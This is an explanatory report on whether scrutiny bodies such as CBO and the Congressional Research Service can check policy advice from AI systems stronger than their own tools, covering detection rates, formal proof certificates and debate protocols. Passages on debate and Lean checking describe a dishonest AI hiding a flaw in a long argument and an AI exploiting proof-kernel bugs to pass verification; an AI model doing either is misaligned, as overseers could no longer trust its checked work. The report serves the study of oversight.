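# Can scrutiny bodies check advice from AI systems more capable than their own tools?

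## What scrutiny bodies do, and what a more capable adviser changes

A scrutiny body is an official body, independent of the government department it reviews, that estimates or examines the effects of proposed policies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this for the US Congress, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for the United Kingdom's public finances, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board inside the European Commission. Such bodies exist because a department that wants a programme also produces the first estimates of what it will cost and whom it will help, and has reasons to be optimistic about both. Analysts with no stake in the proposal check those estimates before anyone votes or signs.

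This arrangement developed for advice written by people, who usually had much the same training as the reviewers. Departments have begun to use AI systems to draft rules, sort evidence and summarise bills. Systems that do this well may soon produce whole recommendations, with options compared and costs calculated, at a standard that reviewers cannot reach. In this report, the adviser is the AI system that produced a recommendation, and the capability gap is the amount by which it outperforms the staff and tools that check it. An official who receives advice with a reviewer's approval needs to know how far to rely on that approval, which depends on how the reviewers work, what kind of gap they face, and how often they approve wrong advice.

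### Two kinds of review

Some scrutiny bodies make their own estimate. Others read the department's analysis and judge it.

CBO is the clearest example of the first kind. Congress created it in 1974 to have an alternative to the figures of the Office of Management and Budget, the President's own budget office. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes its work. The law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. The estimate normally covers federal spending and revenue over the next five or ten years, and CBO must explain the basis for it. Analysts take the bill as written, without guessing what Congress meant or might later change. They draw on government statistics, research literature and outside experts, and aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. They also estimate how people will respond,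 such as how many of those entitled to a benefit will claim it. Each year CBO estimates the effects of the President's budget in the same way, using its own economic forecast instead of the administration's, so that Congress can compare the two sets of results. It makes no policy recommendations, and its estimates are advisory, since the budget committees decide whether to enforce a limit.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board belongs to the second kind. It reads the draft impact assessment that a Commission department writes for a major proposal and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department normally has to rework and resubmit the assessment. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee does similar work on British regulation, rating departments' assessments as fit or not fit for purpose. In the United States, the Office of Information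 and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews agencies' significant draft rules before publication.

The OBR writes the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, but government departments work out the cost of individual tax and benefit measures. The OBR questions the departments before it certifies a figure as reasonable and central, meaning about as likely to prove too high as too low.

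An estimating body can work from the bill without following the department's reasoning, but it needs data, models and specialists in every subject that comes before it. If its figure differs from the department's, the difference alone does not show which is right. An examining body needs fewer people because the department has already done the work, and a good examiner needs only enough knowledge to find the weaknesses in it. But the examiner depends on the department's assessment, and has to think unprompted of any awkward possibility the department left out.

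Estimating the cost of legislation takes a lot of work. CBO has roughly 270 staff and typically publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year. Its director, Phillip Swagel, put the 2024 count at about 1,100 (*Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, for fiscal 2026). In 2025, when one very large budget bill also brought thousands of requests for technical help, CBO published 779 (*Recent Publications and Work in Progress*, 2026). Another 270 were in preparation on 31 December, nearly all of them for bills that committees had already approved. The estimates vary so much in size that an average per analyst would mean little. One of the pending bills would change the home state of the National Woman's Relief Corps to Illinois, while others would alter health insurance or banking law.

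Formal estimates are only part of CBO's work. *The Congressional Budget Office’s Mission* (2026) records that the agency analysed 2,809 amendments from 419 members of Congress during work on a single defence bill, for fiscal 2026. That is more than ten amendments per employee. In his testimony on the fiscal 2027 request, Swagel reported 274 positions in March 2026 and said that the number would have to fall to about 268, because cybersecurity costs had risen after someone gained unauthorised access to some of the agency's email in autumn 2025. He requested funding for 285. At a Senate hearing in April, which Roll Call covered in *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026), he said that "there's way more requests for cost estimates than we can provide" and that he hoped AI tools would let his staff get deeper into the backlog. CBO was therefore short of capacity before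 it had to deal with any AI adviser.

### Where AI-written material already enters government

The most ambitious plan on record for writing regulations with AI comes from the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica described the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini, Google's AI model, could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He entered a topic suggested by an audience member, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, although one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes,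 and that within 30 days an idea could become a complete draft rule ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Writing a complex rule normally takes months and sometimes years. According to one staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

The plan's progress is harder to establish. The account rests largely on meeting notes and attendees' memories. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to lead a wider federal effort, and one called such talk marketing. But other agencies are moving in the same direction on a smaller scale. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) lists tools that agencies have reported, including systems that sort public comments on proposed rules and a Treasury tool that finds regulations to rescind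 and drafts the documents for doing so.

Employees said the Transportation plan would turn their job into proofreading. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, doubts that proofreading would satisfy US law (Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Agencies must weigh the relevant factors, answer public comments and fully defend any model that informs a rule, and courts can strike down rules that rest on factual or logical errors. Ascher concludes that an agency would have to confirm independently that an AI draft's reasoning is sound, which could take about as much human work as writing the rule in the usual way. He concedes that no court has yet tested this argument. If he is right, the first check on AI-written rules should happen inside the department, before any scrutiny body sees them, and most of the time Zerzan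 hopes to save would be lost.

In Britain, the AI tools have so far done simpler work. Consult, which the UK government built for its own officials, sorts replies to public consultations into themes. By the government's account, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports these figures and the government's claim that wider use could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year. It also reports that the Italian Senate has used AI to group similar amendments and flag those that look like filibustering, and that New Zealand's law drafters have tried it for first drafts of explanatory notes.

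Some AI text reaches reviewers without anyone planning it. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that in June 2026 US Representative Anna Paulina Luna said "most staff" use AI, after the summary of one of her amendments reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it (Claude is Anthropic's chatbot). A reviewer can tell from a phrase like that where the text came from, but most such text carries no label.

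The same tools can also help people who do the checking. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia wrote a simple, cheap AI program to look for mistakes in draft legislation, and it flagged wording that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since encouraged the Estonian parliament to consider using AI on its bills. The program found a loophole that the usual process had missed, but one case does not establish how often such a program finds real errors or how many false ones it reports.

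In all these cases the AI system is not a full adviser, because it only sorts, summarises or drafts, and an official still decides which policy to pursue. Ascher thinks the Transportation plan goes further and lets the model decide. Zerzan's reported remarks focus on how many rules can be written and how quickly, so they could also have a milder meaning, that political appointees decide and Gemini writes the justification. Either way, reviewers receive a long document that may contain reasoning no person has worked through.

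### What reviewers' own tools have managed

Reviewers might respond by using AI themselves. The best-documented official attempt to do this in Congress is by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), its in-house research arm. CRS is not strictly a scrutiny body, because it informs Congress rather than judging departments' proposals, but its staff face the same flow of bills and hold themselves to similar standards of accuracy and neutrality.

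CRS has a large backlog of bills to summarize. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that the service was developing five generative AI models to help with the summaries and hoped to start using them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). In June 2026 his successor, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Legis1, a policy news service and a secondhand source for the hearing, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean fewer than 90 were acceptable.

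This poor result supports a narrower conclusion than the warning about AI in general that committee members took from it. Donfried did not name the six models, but the test ran for two years and ended by June 2026, so it must have begun around the middle of 2024. Some of the models were probably already on hand when Newlen spoke that spring, and models have improved a great deal since then. CRS treats the question as open and plans to spend fiscal 2027 comparing five current tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

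The 3% is also an average over six models, one of which could have been much better than the rest. If the six wrote equal numbers of summaries and a single model wrote every acceptable one, that model's rate would still have been below 18%. If CRS added a newer model late and tried it on only a few bills, its rate could have been higher than that without changing the total much. The figure does not show how close the rejected summaries came to passing, or how many first drafts by human analysts would have passed the same test unedited. A model could also be bad at writing neutral summaries but useful for finding errors in someone else's analysis, as the Estonian program suggests, or the reverse.

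The test does show how long an institution like CRS takes to find out what its tools can do. CRS spent two years evaluating models, and by the time Donfried reported, much of what she had learned was about models that few people would now choose. The next evaluation will last twelve months. Meanwhile, CRS has lowered its aim. Donfried told the committee that her staff had broken the writing of a summary into steps and now hoped to use AI for an early one, picking out the bills heading for a floor vote so that analysts can work on those first (Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, said at the same hearing that one congressman's team had already built its own AI tool for summarising introduced bills (Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks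 at Full Committee Hearing*).

### Reasoning, volume and access

"More capable than the checker" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. Three gaps matter.

The reasoning gap opens when the adviser reasons better than the people and tools that review it. It sees a consequence they would have missed, or builds a statistical model they cannot follow. Scrutiny bodies have long handled a mild form of this gap by hiring experts. CBO brings in consultants for health policy, agriculture and economic forecasting, because a generalist cannot assess everything. When the adviser is a person in a department, reviewers can usually find someone of comparable skill, often a former colleague. If an AI adviser surpassed all available experts, there would be nobody to hire. Reviewers could then miss real mistakes, or reject correct conclusions because the argument looked strange to them.

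It is difficult to tell from the public record whether such a gap already exists in policy analysis. Neither the Transportation demonstration nor the CRS test is evidence of one, since in both the output fell short of what a competent official would write. But both used whatever models a government office had available, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

A volume gap can open whenever an adviser writes faster than reviewers can read, even if the adviser isn't clever. Zerzan told colleagues that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and that "we're flooding the zone", and a reviewing office that receives several times as many drafts has to give each of them less attention. Congress's own bill drafters seem to be receiving a flood of poor AI-written text, judging by the headline of TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of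 Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). The post also recalls that, for much of the period after the Second World War, members of Congress agreed on the concept for a tax bill first. Ward Hussey, who drafted the House's tax bills, then questioned the staff closely about their choices and the alternatives before anyone wrote statutory language. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to demand the language first.

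A finished text used to be some evidence of thought, because a person who spends weeks on a proposal tends to run into its difficulties. Language models can produce the text without those weeks of work, so a reviewer can no longer take length, polish and a full set of footnotes as a sign that anyone has considered the obvious objections. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, sees the same thing happening to public consultations, where the effort of writing to the government once limited how many people did so.

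The access gap concerns which models and which data reviewers may use. A scrutiny body might be able to run a model as strong as the adviser but have no access to one. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A developer may also choose to keep its best system unreleased. If a department, or a company that advises it, is a vetted partner and the reviewing body is not, the gap between them comes from who has been approved for access.

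Confidentiality is a second obstacle. According to Legis1, congressional offices cannot put confidential material into the free versions of commercial chatbots because those are not closed systems. CRS and its parent, the Library of Congress, have both asked for money to address this. CRS wants $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and AI developers and for models that it could train on legislative data and trust with private drafts. The Library wants $5.4 million for its own AI platform. Newlen, by then acting Librarian of Congress, told appropriators that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress" (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026)). CBO buys AI platforms from its ordinary budget, and in March 2026 it had only initial rules for their use and was still developing fuller ones.

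The third obstacle, access to data, is unrelated to AI. For many years the Department of Education gave CBO figures on the incomes of students who receive federal grants and loans. In summer 2024 the department began to get some of those figures directly from the tax authority, which made them federal tax information that CBO has no legal right to see for this purpose. Swagel warned Congress that the change would significantly diminish CBO's ability to analyse student aid from spring 2026. An AI adviser inside the department could use the full data, but its reviewers at CBO could not do so until Congress amends the law, however good their model was.

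These gaps often occur together, and one can be mistaken for another. A reviewer who uses an outdated model because the current one is barred from confidential drafts will appear to have a reasoning gap when the problem is access. Money and legislation can close an access gap, and faster tools may narrow a volume gap. There is nothing obvious to buy that would close a true reasoning gap, so most of the disagreement over reviewing AI advice concerns that one.

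### An invented example: the heating payment

The following case and all its figures are invented to show what reviewers would see.

A government pays 10 million households £200 a year each towards heating, at a cost of £2 billion. An AI adviser recommends replacing this with £300 for the 4 million poorer households, who would have to claim it. The other 6 million would get nothing.

If all 4 million households claimed the new £300 payment, it would cost £1.2 billion and save £800 million. But some will not hear of the change, some will find the form too hard, and some will be too proud to claim. If 70% claim, 1.2 million households miss out, the payment costs £0.84 billion and the saving is £1.16 billion. If 90% claim, 0.4 million miss out, the cost is £1.08 billion and the saving is £0.92 billion. So the policy saves more money when more poor households miss out. Each of those households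 loses the £200 it used to receive, while a household that claims is £100 better off.

The adviser's report rests on 400 claims. About 300 are facts and citations, such as the number of households in each income band or the finding of a published study. Another 80 are calculations. Fifteen are estimates of behaviour, including the take-up rate. The last five are choices about which options to compare and how much weight to give savings, hardship and simplicity.

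The take-up rate is a decisive assumption, meaning one that would change the recommendation if it were wrong. A minister who would accept 0.4 million poor households going without might well refuse to accept 1.2 million. Most of the other claims are not decisive. If the report gives the wrong year for a study, for example, somebody should correct it, but the recommendation stands.

An estimating body would treat the proposal as CBO treats a benefit bill. Its analysts would look at take-up in comparable schemes, form their own view, and publish an estimated saving with an explanation. They would not need to read the adviser's report. An examining body would start from the report and ask how the adviser reached its take-up rate, whether the schemes it used for comparison really were comparable, and why it had not considered paying the 4 million automatically from existing records. Neither body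 has much standing to judge the weights, because ministers decide how much hardship a given saving justifies, but reviewers can point out that the recommendation depends on them.

In this review, a volume gap would mean that the reviewers receive forty such reports in a month and have time to read four. An access gap would mean that the adviser has used household tax records that the reviewers are not allowed to see. A reasoning gap would mean that the adviser has derived its take-up rate from a model of how information spreads between neighbours, and the reviewers have read the derivation twice and cannot tell whether it is correct.

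### What makes a check meaningful

If the reviewers pass the heating report, the minister's confidence in it should rise by an amount that depends on two properties of the check. Its detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of right recommendations it rejects. "Wrong" describes the recommendation as a whole, so a report with a misdated citation can still make the right recommendation.

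Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these with how often the adviser errs in the first place. Write w for the share of advice that is wrong before any review, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then the share of passed advice that is wrong equals

w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

The top line is the wrong advice that slips through. The bottom line is everything that gets through, wrong and right together.

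If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a check rejects 5% of right advice, it rejects 45 of the 900 right recommendations and passes 855. The remaining results depend on its detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations it rejects.

| Detection rate | Wrong advice passed | Right advice passed | Share of passed advice that is wrong | Share of rejected advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
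| 90% | 10 | 855 | about 1.2% | about 67% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | about 8.6% | about 31% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% | 10% |

With a detection rate of 90%, a pass cuts the minister's risk from 10% to a little over 1%. With a detection rate of 20%, it cuts the risk only to about 8.6%, which would hardly justify a delay. In the last row, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, and a pass leaves the risk at 10%. The same holds for any starting figure, because the formula returns w whenever d equals f. If a check rejected right advice more often than wrong advice, it would be worse than useless, since a pass would make error slightly more likely. That could happen if reviewers favoured fluent, familiar-sounding reports and the adviser's mistakes were fluent and familiar while its correct insights were odd.

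A check is meaningful if wrong advice is clearly more likely to fail it than right advice, however strict the check is. A reviewer who rejects half of all advice at random looks strict but provides no information about whether the advice is right, because the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 50%.

The adviser's error rate before review also affects how often the reviewers' objections are right. Suppose the adviser improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, while the reviewers keep their 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they now catch 9 of the 10 wrong ones but also reject about 50 of the 990 right ones. Roughly 85 in every 100 rejections are therefore mistaken, and ministers will notice that the reviewers are usually wrong when they object. The check is as good as before at telling wrong advice from right, but it will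 be much harder to defend, and officials who learn to dismiss objections lose its protection against wrong advice. A low error rate in the advice that passes review doesn't show that the review works. If only 1% of passed advice proves wrong, that may be entirely because the adviser is good, since a review that did nothing would have the same record.

The volume of advice also affects the detection and false alarm rates. Suppose the reviewers with the 90% detection rate can read only one report in five and let the rest through. Across all the advice, their detection rate falls to 18% and their false alarm rate to 1%, and about 8.4% of what passes is wrong. That is slightly better than when reviewers who catch only a fifth of the errors read everything thoroughly. Officials can avoid most of the damage if they know which reports the reviewers read, but they can't tell if every report carries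 the same stamp.

None of this is useful without an estimate of the detection rate, the share of other people's errors that a scrutiny body's work exposes, and scrutiny bodies do not ordinarily measure it. CBO publishes reviews comparing its projections with what later happened, which is more than many institutions do, but those reviews cover only the accuracy of its own figures. To measure the detection rate, someone would have to know which of the recommendations under review were wrong.

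A check's detection rate also depends on the type of error. In the heating case, the 300 facts and 80 calculations make up 95% of the report's claims, and a diligent team could verify every one of them. Suppose it does, but the adviser has assumed 90% take-up and the true figure will be 70%. The citations are genuine and the sums are correct, so the report passes, just as it would have with the right take-up rate. The team's check may be close to perfect at detecting invented sources or bad arithmetic, but for the take-up assumption, which the minister's decision depends on, its detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate.

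## The view that a weaker checker is enough

People can often confirm an answer that they could never have found. Confirming it may take only routine steps, even if finding it took a long search or a rare insight, and the checker doesn't need to follow how the adviser got there. On this view, a scrutiny body with only modest AI of its own could still check a much stronger adviser, provided that the adviser supplies the right material with its answer. The gap in reasoning ability would then matter much less than it seems to when reviewers face a derivation they can't understand.

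### Certificates

Suppose someone wants to write 8,633 as the product of two smaller numbers. Dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) finds a factor, 89, on the twenty-fourth attempt. Someone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues announced that they had factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core roughly 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply their two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

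The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning material delivered with an answer that lets a weaker checker confirm the answer without having to find it. Wrong factors always fail the multiplication and right ones always pass, so the detection rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero. These rates are the same whoever supplies the factors, so the checker does not need to judge the adviser's ability or honesty, and the check does not get worse as advisers improve.

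Some claims have no known certificate of this kind. If a delivery firm says it has a route of under 500 km through all its stops, anyone can add up the distances, but nobody knows a general way to produce a quickly checkable proof that no shorter route exists. Recommendations often involve the second sort of claim, because calling one option the best is also a claim about all the others.

A mathematical proof is the most general certificate people have, because a reader who could never have found it can still follow it step by step. In practice, authors leave gaps for experts to fill, and referees can spend years checking a long proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of that work, because its users write statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that this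 suits AI-written mathematics because a small trusted program, the kernel, does the checking, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians put this arrangement to its hardest test so far, with the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros. If true, it would reveal a good deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

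On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. In the note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he admitted to presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Nobody could have read the code in a reasonable time. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified that the proof was correct.

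The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that a mathematician had published eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, a blog that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs. The questions are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

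A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The Xena post has a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and likewise for higher powers. The Lean version looks right but also allows zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³ it is false. An author could also write down something trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Alpöge and Claude used an existing statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* and which was already part of Mathlib. The communities put Mathlib's version in a file by itself, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. A reader can find out which theorem the code states from only two of its 175,187 files, as *The Lean proof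 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, points out.

The most detailed record of the other checks is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. He reports that all 175,187 files compiled without an error on the day of the release. He also looked for hidden assumptions, because Lean accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof, and an author could cheat by declaring a difficult step to be an axiom. Alpöge's five main theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland then compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out a hidden change to the definition of the zeta function.

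The proof's individual steps still had to be checked. Running unfamiliar code is risky, so the checkers worked mainly on an export, a 62-gigabyte file that contains only the proof and cannot run anything. By the evening of 20 November Sutherland had these results.

| Checker | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted every file separately; still running on the export |
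| nanoda | Independent program in Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Accepted every file; five needed a higher limit on steps |
| con-leche | Claude, under a Lean developer's supervision | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche into Rust | Older version declined, because it did not support one kind of definition |

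The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. Sutherland's run of the official kernel on that file was still in progress on 22 November, according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), though someone else may have finished a run earlier. The same kernel had already accepted every file separately, so the delay hardly weakens the result.

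The weak point in this arrangement is the checking software, because a capable adviser might find it easier to exploit a bug in the kernel than to prove the theorem. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs, and his team had to repair several in August. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. As a defence, he supervised the writing of con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it will never accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

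Claude wrote the Riemann proof, con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is reasonable to question how independent all this is. But nanoda and lean4lean are older programs by other people, the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a proof checker follows fixed rules and works nothing like a language model. A false theorem would get through only if several programs in different languages all had flaws that made them accept the same proof.

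Human review of a rival proof has taken much longer than the one-day check. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it after the 17 million lines had passed the check. The delay is partly because Masullo had not finished writing, but his readers also have to judge each step for themselves.

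Mathematicians understand much less of the proof than the machines have confirmed. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as quoted from The Register in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checkers. Its documentation warns that no mathematician has read it from start to finish, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has broken the central argument into 15 steps, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes his 265-page account as incomplete. At the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that no full independent review by people was yet known.

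This would be a bigger problem for a government than for mathematicians, who can wait for an explanation. A budget office has to give the basis for its figures, and a minister has to defend a decision in public. "The program accepted it" would be a poor answer to a citizen who has lost a benefit, even though it would be a good reason to believe the figure.

### Debate

Many questions have answers that a program cannot check line by line. For these, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other. They take turns making short statements about the same question, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

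A judge can settle a large dispute this way by looking at a small part of it. In the invented heating case, suppose the adviser counts 4 million poorer households and a rival system counts 4.3 million. Each total is the sum of figures for 512 local areas, which the judge has no time to add up, so each side gives one subtotal for the first 256 areas and another for the rest. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the debate moves to that half. After nine halvings they disagree about a single area, and the judge looks up its figure in the published count. The side with the false total has had to defend a false number at every stage, and the judge can check the last one. With a million areas it would take twenty halvings.

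Irving and colleagues describe the gain using complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need. A judge with limited time and a certificate can settle the problems in a class called NP, which includes factorisation and the question of whether a route under 500 km exists. By watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle the problems in a class called PSPACE. This class also covers the claim that no shorter route exists, because the opponent can win by producing one. It includes many questions about who can force a win in a board game, since the two sides can play the game out in front of the judge. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, though almost all specialists believe it is.

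Real systems do not play perfectly, real judges make mistakes, and experiments on debate have had mixed results. The theory also has a problem that would remain even if the judge never made a mistake.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute over households, the honest side can work out every subtotal, so it always knows which half to attack. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which the honest side can't tell where to attack. For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps that must all hold, one of which is false. The honest side may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, because it conflicts with much else the system has learned, and still be unable to say which step fails. The dishonest side may not know either, but it only has to produce a long argument in which each step looks plausible.

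A judge with time to examine 10 of the 1,000 steps will find the bad one 1% of the time, and would have to examine 900 to find it 90% of the time. The honest side's protests do not help much, because a dishonest debater facing a sound argument would also claim that it contained a mistake somewhere. The judge would therefore reject sound arguments by believing such protests and accept unsound ones by ignoring them.

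The Riemann proof is also a very long argument, with about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in its export, but its checkers did not have to sample them, and con-leche checked them all in a few minutes. The difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found arises when each step takes some of a judge's time, as most steps in a policy argument do.

### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to remove the need to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, without having to say which is false. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate then continues in the same way on that smaller claim until it reaches a question the judge can answer.

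If neither system knows where the flaw in the 1,000-step argument is, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is then about 37%, which is far too low to accept the conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that these estimates are too low, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

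But an estimator could do the same to an argument with no flaw in it. An honest prover would want to raise each probability from 99.9% to 100%, and no judge could settle so small a difference with a reasonable amount of work. Yet over 1,000 steps, that difference separates a certain conclusion from one that is probably false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which means roughly that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. An average of 1,000 survey replies is stable because it would hardly move if each reply had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, but a chain in which every link has to hold is unstable. This kind of debate would therefore suit arguments with plenty of overlapping evidence, while Lean can handle long chains if each link is purely logical.

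If an argument is not stable, honest players may fail to get a true claim accepted, but the rules still give the prover no reward for a false one. For a reviewer, this would mean more false alarms but no drop in the detection rate. The result also depends on the judge answering the last, smallest questions correctly, on training bringing both systems close to their best play, and on the estimator having about as much computing power as the prover. A scrutiny body with weak AI could therefore supply the judge but not the estimator, so it would need access to a system about as strong as the adviser.

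### What a scrutiny body would demand

A body that took this view would focus on what departments must submit with their advice. It would ask for code it can run, sources tied to individual claims, and a question that someone other than the adviser has set in advance.

With the code, reviewers could reproduce every calculation in the heating report. They would be wise to run it on an isolated machine, as Buzzard does with AI-written Lean. They would also be wise to use their own copy of the data, for the same reason Sutherland compared the Mathlib files. They could also copy Sutherland's search for axioms by requiring the program to list every input it does not calculate. The 90% take-up rate would then appear on a short list of assumptions instead of somewhere among 400 claims. The list would not show whether 90% is right, but reviewers could change the rate to 70% and see at once how many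 more poor households would miss out.

Each of the report's 300 or so facts and citations would need a link to the exact passage or table cell that supports it. A clerk or a fairly weak model can compare a claim with a passage. This comparison can catch invented sources and misquoted figures, but not a relevant study that the adviser left out.

Fixing the question may be the hardest of these demands to meet. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper says it settles a problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. The code in such cases may be valid, but someone who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily think a computer has confirmed the main theorem.

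The same could happen in the heating case if the question were left to the adviser. "Which option saves the most?" and "Which option saves the most without leaving more than half a million poor households worse off?" may have different answers, and correct code for one would not establish the answer to the other. Before the adviser starts work, the reviewers would need to settle the wording and define terms such as "poor" and "worse off". Checking such definitions takes effort. Buzzard gives the example of a recent AI proof about finite groups whose statement depends on roughly 5,600 lines of definitions. He has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

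Under these rules, even a sound recommendation would fail the review if the department had no code or fixed question behind it. How often that happened would depend on how much of a policy recommendation can be backed by code or a fixed question. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board could treat missing material as grounds for a negative opinion.

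## The view that rival models should work out the answer again

A certificate lets reviewers confirm what the adviser has handed over. It does not help with options the adviser never considered, and advice that comes without code or a fixed question may get no useful review at all. An estimating body such as CBO avoids both problems by working out its own figure from the bill. If the adviser reasons better than the body's analysts, the analysts can no longer do this themselves, but they can commission other developers' models to re-derive the recommendation, which means working it out again from the same question and data without seeing the first answer.

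In the invented heating case, the adviser never considered using existing records to pay the 4 million poorer households automatically. A rival model that starts from the problem has a fair chance of proposing this, because it hasn't seen a report that could steer it towards a payment people must claim. If it does, reviewers only have to notice that the adviser didn't list that option.

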